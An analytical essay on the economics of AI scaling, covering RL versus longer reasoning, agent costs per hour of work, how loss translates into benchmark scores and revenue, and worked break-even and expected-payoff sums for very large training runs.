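The slopes also come from the RL methods of 2024 and 2025. Labs have strong reasons to look for better methods but little reason to publish them, so outsiders would probably learn of an improvement late. This makes the millionfold figure a poor guide to how much compute RL will need in a few years, though it isn't evidence that a large improvement has happened.

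### Equal losses, different abilities

GPT-4o and o3 show most clearly how much RL and reasoning have achieved together. Their pretraining losses are almost identical, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a broad index of ability and o3 scores 149. The comparison comes from the December 2026 essay in which Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Faisal notes that the index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from more than 40 benchmarks.

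Epoch AI's scores are close to Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* gives that model 128, and Epoch AI gives o3 about 147, a gap of about 19 points compared with 22 in Anthropic's scores. The frontier score on Epoch's scale rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and has risen by about 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. A 22-point gain would take nearly four years at the old rate and about a year and a half at the new one.

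GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 on Anthropic's index, below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also score differently, at 130, 133 and 140, despite nearly equal losses. Kaplan interprets these results to mean that a model's loss sets a minimum for its capability but no maximum.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reasonably credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL, but o3's score also depended on long reasoning on each question. Ord found that when labs first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. RL made those longer chains useful and also brought a smaller improvement at a fixed length. So some of the 22 points came from training that OpenAI paid for once, and some from reasoning that it pays for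 on every question, but the index can't show how many came from each.

The scores are also weak evidence of diminishing returns within RL. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points on Anthropic's index, while the next tenfold increase in RL, from o1 to o3, added 6.5. The evidence is weak because the first step also included the switch to reasoning.

### What happened in 2026

Ord's conclusion that inference was the remaining route has not held up well. It depended on pretraining staying stalled, but thezvi points out that OpenAI's base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods, which a comparison of three ways to spend compute leaves out.

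Overall progress did not slow either. On Epoch's version of the index, the highest score rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 13 points a year, which is very close to the trend since reasoning models arrived.

RL may have had more gains left than Ord expected, at least at some labs. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people attribute that later change to AI coding agents speeding up research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale RL on reasoning a year or so after OpenAI.

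If that is right, it fits the bargain phase of Ord's account quite well. Each lab would have had one burst of gains while its RL spending was still small, and neither should expect another from the same source. But the two explanations predict much the same scores so far, and data for individual labs are sparse.

Ord's exchange rate could still be roughly correct, since the 2026 figures don't directly contradict it. The forecast failed because it assumed that methods would stay the same and that pretraining had ended when it had only paused.

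### Paying once or paying every time

Whether an improvement comes from training or from longer reasoning matters a good deal to investors. Training is a fixed cost, so its cost per query falls as more people use the model. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every query, however many customers there are. If a capability needs 30 times as many tokens, each query costs about 30 times as much to serve.

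One can work out when training becomes the cheaper option:

break-even queries = extra training cost ÷ extra reasoning cost per query

A hypothetical lab has spent $500 million on pretraining and $50 million on RL, and its model uses 1 cent of reasoning per query. Under Ord's rule, the lab can gain one more step of ability with either ten times the RL, for an extra $450 million, or 3.16 times the reasoning, for an extra 2.16 cents per query. The two options cost the same at about 21 billion queries.

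At a billion queries a day, the lab reaches that number in three weeks, so it should pay for the training. At ten million a day, it would need almost six years, so it should let the model reason for longer instead. Companies with very different numbers of users can therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

The next steps are less attractive. This table assumes that there are a billion queries a day and that reasoning still costs 1 cent per query before each step.

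| Increase in RL spending | Extra cost | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million to $500 million | $450 million | 3 weeks |
| $500 million to $5 billion | $4.5 billion | 7 months |
| $5 billion to $50 billion | $45 billion | 5.7 years |

The second step might pay for itself within the life of a model, but the third almost certainly would not unless the lab could carry the benefit over to later models.

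Falling inference prices further weaken the case for training because they shrink the future savings from it. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises a reply to Ord by Jean-Stanislas Denain, then at Epoch AI. Using results on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, Denain found that the inference cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. This also counts against Ord's worry that capabilities which depend on long reasoning will stay expensive.

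In the example, the second step saves about $7.9 billion a year at constant prices. If the price of reasoning falls steadily by a factor of five each year, the savings total at most $4.9 billion, and the lab takes about 19 months to recover its $4.5 billion. If the price falls tenfold a year, the savings total at most $3.4 billion, so the lab never recovers the money. Growth in use offsets falling prices, and a lab whose traffic grew as fast as prices fell would recover the money in seven months.

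Besides compute, a lab also has to pay for building the tasks on which the model practises during RL. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, so saving money on them carries a risk.

A lab pays for longer reasoning only when a query arrives, but it commits the training money before it knows how good the model will be or how many people will use it. The lab can also charge extra for difficult queries or offer long reasoning as an option. The break-even figure doesn't account for this flexibility, and a cautious investor might accept a somewhat higher expected cost to get it.

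### What agents cost per hour of work

The cost per use matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) asks whether costs have grown even faster.

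Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running a model on a task at its time horizon by the hours a human would need for the task. If time horizons and costs both triple, the hourly cost stays the same and models remain as competitive with human workers as before. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the headline trend in time horizons increasingly reflects work that models can do but that isn't worth paying them to do.

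METR's total spending on its tests could not settle this, because METR runs each agent until its performance stops improving, and often well beyond that point. Ord instead used a METR chart of time horizon against cost for several models, and looked for two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. The saturation point is where a 10 per cent increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent, a threshold Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary.

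At their most cost-effective task lengths, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost far more near the limit of the task lengths they could handle, with Grok 4 at $13 an hour and o3 at $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per attempt. A task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much, so over that range the time horizon grew only as about the 0.3 power of spending. A model fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon, so each completed two-hour task cost around $480, twice the human price, before any cost of spotting the failures.

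Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but notes that the sample was small, that the analysis included no trend line, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been several times too high.

A later analysis of the same question reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of running each successive frontier model at its own 50 per cent horizon had not risen relative to the cost of human labour. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, or under $4 an hour at Ord's human wage, time horizons doubled about every three months. It also found that longer tasks were no more expensive relative to human labour than shorter ones. This comparison covers only the tasks that models completed,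 so it leaves out money spent on failures, which are more common on long tasks.

The two findings can be reconciled. The curves Ord studied clearly show that any one model becomes very expensive as it nears its limit, but the next model can often do the same task well short of its own limit, at a much lower cost. The result with capped spending bears more directly on how costs change over time, so it seems more likely that the growth in time horizons does not depend on ever-higher spending. Ord's figures are still a warning to anyone who budgets for work at the very edge of a new agent's ability.

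Reliability affects the cost per completed task at least as much as the price of compute does. Suppose, as Ord has proposed elsewhere, that an agent's chance of success halves with every additional stretch of task length, h. If failed attempts are easy to spot and the agent can simply try again, it is cheaper than a human on tasks shorter than

h × log2(human hourly cost ÷ agent hourly cost)

If an agent costs $10 an hour, h is two hours, and the human wage is $120 an hour, the limit is about 7 hours. Cutting the agent's cost to $1 an hour raises the limit to about 14 hours, and so does doubling h to four hours while keeping the cost at $10.

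## From lower loss to useful capability to revenue

Customers pay for useful work, such as a translated contract or a repaired program. A small improvement in a model's predictions may make no difference to that work, or it may turn a tool that needs constant checking into one that can run unsupervised. A lab can therefore earn a good return on scaling even when it lowers loss only slightly.

### The condition for rising returns

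Suppose that a model's quality, Q, grows as its training compute to the power a, and that its lifetime earnings, V, grow as quality to the power g. Then

V ∝ Q^g ∝ (C^a)^g = C^s, where s = a × g

Here s is the revenue elasticity, so a 1 per cent rise in training compute, C, raises lifetime earnings by about s per cent. The extra earnings from one more FLOP are proportional to C^(s−1), so they rise with scale only if s exceeds 1.

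| Revenue elasticity, s | Earnings after a tenfold increase in compute | Earnings from one more FLOP, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 0.2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |

If quality means one divided by the total loss, as in Ord's essay, a is 0.05 and g must exceed 20. If it means one divided by the reducible loss, a is 0.154 and g must exceed 6.5. The requirement that g exceed 20 is less extreme than it sounds. Doubling quality on Ord's measure would have to multiply earnings by a million, but it also takes a million times the compute, so earnings only have to keep up with compute.

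Changing the measure of quality changes a and g but not s. Squaring the quality score, for example, doubles a and halves g. Other changes of measure also leave s the same, provided the exponents are calculated at a particular scale. For a model like Chinchilla, with a total loss of 1.97 of which 0.16 is reducible, the 2024 fit gives a = 0.178 for reducible loss. For total loss, a is 0.178 × 0.16/1.97, or about 0.014. The required g is then 5.6 for reducible loss or about 70 for total loss, and both describe the same business. Whether a lab should spend more therefore depends on s, which may itself change with scale, rather than on which loss one chooses to halve.

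An s below 1 doesn't make large runs unprofitable. It means that beyond some size, extra compute earns less than it costs.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

One way to estimate s is to measure how loss affects performance on tasks, and then how that performance affects revenue. The first relationship is already weak. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a multiple-choice score is calculated from a model's predictions. The model assigns the correct answer some probability among all possible continuations. The tester then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

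On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only 40 per cent, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The correlation weakens because a larger model may give more probability to the right answer but still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more.

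Some abilities also appear over a narrow range of loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text. On eight of their 12 test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. (That figure applies only to their text and tokenizer.)

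Scoring can produce such jumps by itself. If an answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, raising the accuracy per token from 70 to 95 per cent raises the success rate from 3 to 60 per cent. But scoring doesn't explain every case. Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which has no all-or-nothing cut-off. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the point at which an ability appears varies randomly between training runs and between steps of a run, even while the loss falls smoothly.

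For a single task, then, g might be close to zero over most of the range and very large near a threshold. A lab sells thousands of kinds of work with different thresholds, so its total earnings should rise more smoothly, though a few very valuable tasks could still cause sudden jumps.

The trends are often too irregular to use. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fell with scale, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text.

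Forecasts work better when less changes between the small models and the large one. According to research cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, even if their size and design differ. There are exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with identical losses performed quite differently, and translation systems that got worse as their loss fell.

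A lab can also skip the loss and predict scores from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with 130 training runs at Apple. They fitted

−ln(p) = K / C^d

where p is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and K and d are constants for each benchmark. The curve is S-shaped, with accuracy rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100 per cent. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst. Going through loss first gave larger errors, because the mistakes of the two steps compound.

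This is good accuracy, but over a short range of scale. The largest of those runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. The runs also used similar training recipes, whereas a lab changes its recipe with every generation of models.

### Tests with a ceiling

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must eventually show diminishing returns to any input. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of answering correctly. A model that starts at 50 per cent would then score 75, 90, 96 and 99 per cent after successive increases. The gains shrink from 25 points to about 2, although the odds triple every time.

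In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) mistakes this effect for a limit on scaling. Shukla plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, against training compute, and concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. Shukla also advises investors to look for applications instead of bigger models.

This figure comes from an S-shaped curve that passes through two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and levels off near 95 per cent. The curve reaches 90 per cent at about 10^25 FLOP. Even a flawless model trained with a thousand times that compute could score only about five points higher, so progress would still appear to have stalled. Shukla is reassured that other types of curve gave similar results at high compute, but any curves with the same ceiling must agree once they are near it. Two anchor models are too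 few to test the curve's shape. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula it is the exponent for model size.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers the same benchmark with a much larger sample of about 7,000 models. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates an attainable score, which only the best 2 per cent of models exceed. These curves were also S-shaped. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the curve for one period described the next period's models well, but in mathematics the curve kept rising. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 per cent on hard competition problems, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

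Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which is evidence against the claim that scale no longer improves performance there. In mathematics, better training brought small models close to the maximum score, so that test is now of little use for measuring the value of size.

### From accuracy to the length of tasks

The last few points on a benchmark may matter a great deal to a customer. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of errors, and in a long task any one error can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this precise. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and can never repair a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate r is

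H = ln(r) / ln(p)

A model with 90 per cent accuracy per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99 per cent accuracy the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9 per cent it can be 693. The last improvement is less than one point on a benchmark, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Real models break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total, a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models that worked without written reasoning became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, and the best of one group fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Reasoning models did not become more error-prone in this way, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Models can also notice and correct mistakes, which makes the formula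 too pessimistic.

The formula removes the ceiling, but it doesn't make returns rise. If we treat a benchmark question as a step, we can combine the formula with the Apple law, because both contain ln(p). Task length then grows as C^d, another power law. If d were 0.3, ten times the compute would double the length. If earnings also rose in proportion to length, s would be 0.3.

To push s above 1 in this example, earnings would have to grow faster than the 3.3rd power of task length. Sinha and colleagues note that people are often paid for their time, and suggest that the length of the tasks an agent can finish may indicate its economic value. But wages are roughly proportional to hours, so ten one-hour jobs pay about as much as one ten-hour job. A long task can be worth more per hour to the buyer, because nobody has to divide up the work and check each piece, and because it can make new projects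 possible. Nobody has measured the size of this premium.

### Altman's claim

Altman makes the best-known argument that the premium is enormous. He claims that intelligence grows only as the logarithm of resources, but that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. He therefore sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

Suppose intelligence rises by one point for each tenfold increase in compute. If each point multiplies value by the same factor, value is exponential in intelligence and s is constant. The factor must be ten for s to equal 1. "Super-exponential" means that the factor keeps growing. If successive points multiplied value by 2, 4, 8 and 16, s would be 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, and returns would start to rise at the fourth step.

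One can always define intelligence as the logarithm of compute, so the open question is whether s grows with scale and passes 1, which the essay does not measure. Altman also counts data and the compute for running models as resources, so even if his claim were correct, it would not give the return on a larger training run alone.

A lab's revenue can also fall short of the value its AI creates for society. In *Three Observations*, Altman also writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and he compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread throughout the economy while few people think about transistor companies. If that comparison holds, AI could be extremely valuable and most of the value could go to its users.

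### What better models are worth to the people using them

Two randomised trials measured the economic effect of training compute directly. In the first, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators worked either without help or with one of 13 language models. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3 per cent faster and earned 16.1 per cent more per minute, including bonuses for quality. The elasticity of earnings per minute with respect to training compute was therefore log10(1.161), or about 0.065. Each tenfold increase cut the time taken by 21 per cent for less skilled translators and by 5 per cent for more skilled ones.

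The second trial (Merali 2025, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6 per cent less time per task, an elasticity near 0.03, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect (p ≈ 0.31). Larger models also tended to be newer, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better methods.

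These figures measure workers' productivity, but a lab earns money from the improvement over working without AI, which can grow much faster than productivity in percentage terms. Suppose a translator produces $100 of work unaided and $120 with a first model, and that ten times the compute raises output by a further 16.1 per cent, to $139. The model's contribution rises from $20 to $39, an elasticity with respect to compute of about 0.29. If the first model had already raised output to $145, the elasticity would be 0.18. As the model's share of output grows, the elasticity falls towards 0.065, which is the elasticity of total output.

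All these values are far below 1. But the trials fixed the workers and tasks in advance, and most tasks took less than half an hour. The trials leave out new customers and work that only a stronger model could do, where Altman expects most of the value.

The second trial also suggests that people using the strongest models made the models' work worse. When graders marked the models' own answers to the analytical tasks, ten times the compute added half a point on a seven-point scale. When people used the models and submitted the result, the grade stayed at about 4.3 whichever model they had, even though the strongest models scored between 5 and 6 on their own. If customers learn to leave good output unchanged, s could rise without any change in the models.

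### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with human experts by expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent would achieve more than the experts only on budgets below that horizon.

The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. METR estimated the human cost of a 1 per cent speed-up at about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates of the work behind each record. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that re-testing confirmed, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

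The dollar amounts depend heavily on the human benchmark. If people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of the speed-up that Opus 4.8 found and half of GPT-5.5's. Stronger models have appeared since.

The jump from zero is the interesting part for estimating s. An agent that costs more than a person for the same result has no market for that work, but a modest improvement can create one. Near that point, the elasticity is briefly very high. The sums were still small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the contest.

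A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more revenue. At the horizon, the buyer saves nothing by using the agent, because people would have done as well for the same money. The buyer saves the most at a smaller budget, where another dollar achieves as much spent on the agent as on people. If agents improve until their returns no longer fall off faster than people's, the two curves may never cross. The horizon would then have no finite value, but there would still be a limit to what a customer would pay.

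### Why revenue growth does not reveal s

Comparing a lab's revenue directly with its compute skips all these steps. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, makes this comparison in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). From 2023 to 2025, the company's compute grew 9.5-fold and its annualised revenue about tenfold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of compute growth gives an elasticity of 1.02, just above 1, the threshold for increasing returns.

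This number is not s. Friar counts all of OpenAI's computing capacity, including the chips that serve customers. A company with more demand than it can serve will earn more from extra chips even if its models never improve, and Friar believes more compute would have brought faster adoption in those years. Revenue also pays for the next round of compute, so causation runs in both directions.

Even with figures for training compute alone, the trend would not be enough to determine s, because much else changed at the same time. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes falling costs, greater capability and wider adoption as working together to produce revenue. When several causes grow steadily together, many values of s fit the trend equally well. Suppose a lab's revenue grows 3.2-fold a year and its training compute grows fourfold, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the field.

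| Assumed s | Yearly revenue growth due to training compute | Yearly growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.83 | 3.2 times | none |
| 1.2 | 5.3 times | 0.6 times |

Every row produces the same revenue. The last is possible too, if price cuts and competition would have shrunk the business without better models.

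A lab could estimate s better by training two models by the same method with different amounts of compute, offering them at the same price to randomly chosen customers, and comparing what the customers spend over several months. This experiment would still miss customers who join because of a model's reputation, and it would take a long time to pick up new uses. No lab has published such a test, so for now anyone valuing a training run should try a wide range for s, from about 0.1 to a little over 1. The trials support the lower part of that range for work that people already do with AI, while values above 1 depend mainly on uses that don't exist yet.

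## Working out the expected payoff of one very large training run

The compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation of models may need $1 billion to $10 billion each (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

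Labs rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders work it out from the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. For Nvidia's H800 chip, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 per cent and $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Across their full ranges, the cost varies from $120 million to $560 million, so it may be uncertain by a factor of nearly five even when the compute is known exactly. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost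 about $1.1 billion at 25 per cent and $2. Most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, so their final runs may have cost a few hundred million dollars or much less.

Spending on training runs has sometimes fallen short of expectations. In 2024 Dario Amodei thought developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its 2024 budget on all its final training runs combined, including GPT-4.5's.

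That was about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The share was 12 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 per cent at its rival MiniMax. The rest of OpenAI's spending went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. By the time a lab decides on a final run, it has already spent much of this money and cannot recover it, so the decision should depend only on costs it can still avoid. Most salaries should be left out too, because a lab would keep most of its research staff whichever run it chose. Epoch AI estimated that these staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model.

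A $10 billion run would still be an enormous commitment. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly that much on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### What goes into the sum

A run is worth its cost if it leaves the lab better off than it would have been without it:

payoff = earnings with the new model − earnings without it − cost of the run

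Earnings here are revenue minus the cost of serving customers. In practice the lab would go through these steps.

1. Estimate the cost it can still avoid, including whatever the same chips could have earned in other uses.
2. Estimate what the new model would earn each month, and subtract what the best model it would otherwise sell would earn.
3. Multiply the difference by the number of months before a newer model replaces this one.
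4. Repeat the calculation for every plausible value of the uncertain quantities, and average the results, weighting each by its probability.
5. Do the same for several sizes of run, and pick the size with the highest average.

A lab can also enlarge a run by training longer on the same chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But each extra month delays sales, and methods and chips improve in the meantime, so a rival that starts later with a shorter run may finish with a better model.

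### One billion dollars or ten

Suppose, for illustration, that a run costing C billion dollars produces a model that earns 6 × C^s billion dollars over its lifetime, before subtracting the cost of training. Here s is the revenue elasticity, and compute is proportional to cost. A $1 billion run earns $6 billion and nets $5 billion for any value of s. The table shows a $10 billion run.

| Revenue elasticity, s | Earnings | Net of training cost | Compared with the $1 billion run |
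|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $7.6 billion | −$2.4 billion | $7.4 billion worse |
| 0.3 | $12.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion worse |
| 0.5 | $19.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $4.0 billion better |

In the middle row, the large run is profitable but still the wrong choice, because $9 billion of extra training brings in only $6 billion of extra earnings. The large run is the better choice only if 10^s is more than 2.5, so s must exceed about 0.4. The trials with translators and consultants suggest that s is lower, so in this example the main reason to spend $10 billion is work that nobody yet pays an AI to do.

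If the lab considers the three values equally likely, the large run nets $2.8 billion on average, and the lab should choose the small one. The average is higher than the $2.0 billion in the middle row because earnings rise faster at higher values of s. A lab that used only its average estimate of s would undervalue the large run, though it would make the same decision here.

### The best size of run

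There is no reason to consider only two sizes. If K is what a $1 billion run earns (6 in the example), the lab wants the C that makes K × C^s − C as large as possible. For s below 1, that is the point where one more dollar of training brings in exactly one more dollar of earnings:

s × K × C^(s−1) = 1, so C = (s × K)^(1/(1−s))

At this size, training costs a fraction s of the model's lifetime earnings, so a lab that believes s is 0.3 should expect to spend 30 per cent of those earnings on training.

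| Revenue elasticity, s | Best size of run | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.57 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 0.3 | $2.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 0.5 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.7 | $120 billion | $51 billion |
| 0.8 | $2,500 billion | $640 billion |

The best size depends heavily on s. Two people who disagree only about whether s is 0.5 or 0.7 will recommend runs that differ in cost by a factor of 13. The bottom row shows that when s is high, the supply of money, chips or customers limits the run before diminishing returns do. It isn't a serious recommendation, since s would surely fall long before one model earned over $3 trillion. At s = 1 or above, the formula gives no best size, and in this example a larger run always pays better.

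If the three original values of s are equally likely, the best single choice is a run of about $2.7 billion. It nets $3.9 billion if s is 0.1 and $7.2 billion if s is 0.5. Its average net payoff across all three values is $5.5 billion, which is higher than that of either the $1 billion run or the $10 billion run. A lab that debates only whether to do the $10 billion run can miss this option.

### The value of a pilot

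If the lab could learn s before committing, it would choose the $1 billion run for an s of 0.1 or 0.3, and the $10 billion run for an s of 0.5. The average payoff would be (5 + 5 + 9)/3, or $6.3 billion, compared with $5 billion without the information. A pilot that reveals s is therefore worth up to $1.3 billion, less the cost of any delay. If the lab can choose any size of run, the pilot is worth about $1.0 billion, because the $2.7 billion run already limits the loss from not knowing s.

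Real pilots give less certain results, and their value falls quickly as they become less reliable. With two sizes to choose from, a pilot that indicates only whether s is 0.5 or lower, and is right 80 per cent of the time in either case, is worth about $0.36 billion. If it is right less than about 72 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the small run would be the lab's best choice whatever the result.

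Pilot experiments inside the lab can measure only one of the two effects combined in s, the effect of compute on quality. To measure the other, the effect of quality on earnings, the lab has to sell something. This is another reason to favour a mid-sized run, which earns money while showing how much more customers will pay for a better model.

### Ladders of small runs

Labs estimate the technical part by extrapolating from a series of small runs of increasing size. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) describe this method in detail in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 435 small models to find good settings, such as the width of the network and the amount of text per training step. From these they kept four sizes, the largest with 411 million parameters, and trained the smallest a second time on far more text. They then fitted a scaling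 law to the losses from these five runs.

That law predicted the loss of two much larger models, each trained with about 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. One had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual number of tokens per parameter. The extra text shifted the curve but left the scaling exponent about the same, so a lab can predict the loss of such a run from a series of smaller runs, most of which use the usual ratio.

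To predict test results, Gadre and colleagues added a second step:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss, ε is roughly the error rate from guessing, and k and γ are fitted constants. This step needed a bigger ladder that included one model with 1.4 billion parameters. It predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point for a model trained with 20 times the ladder's compute. Results on individual tasks were often hard to predict.

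If the same ratios held for a $10 billion run, a ladder to forecast its loss would cost about $33 million, and one to forecast its average test score would cost about $500 million. The loss ladder is clearly a bargain, but the test-score ladder would cost a large share of what even a perfect pilot is worth in the example, and it still would not show what customers will pay. Neither figure includes the cost of searching for good settings.

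Ladders also involve more judgement than you would guess from the neat curves. Gadre and colleagues left out a group of models that did better than the trend, apparently because those models had taken more training steps than their neighbours. That was reasonable, but another team might have kept them and fitted a different trend.

### When small runs mislead

A ladder of small runs predicts a large run well only if the method works the same way at both scales. Suppose a new method lowers the reducible loss by 10 per cent in the smallest run but has a scaling exponent of 0.140, against 0.154 for the old method. The new method is still 4 per cent better at the top of the ladder, after a hundredfold increase in compute, but it is 4 per cent worse in a final run that uses 300 times more compute than that.

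A lab that compared the two methods at a single small size would choose the wrong one. If it compared them at several sizes, it would see the advantage shrink from 10 to 4 per cent, unless random variation between runs hid the change. The safest check is a test run close to the final scale, but a run with a tenth of the final compute costs about a tenth as much as the final run. Some problems may show up only at full scale, where a lab uses more chips and more text than it has before.

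Even an accurate forecast of the loss can fail to predict the abilities customers care about, because particular abilities may appear suddenly. A ladder of smaller training runs that predicts the average loss correctly could therefore be badly wrong about programming ability, which might bring in most of the revenue.

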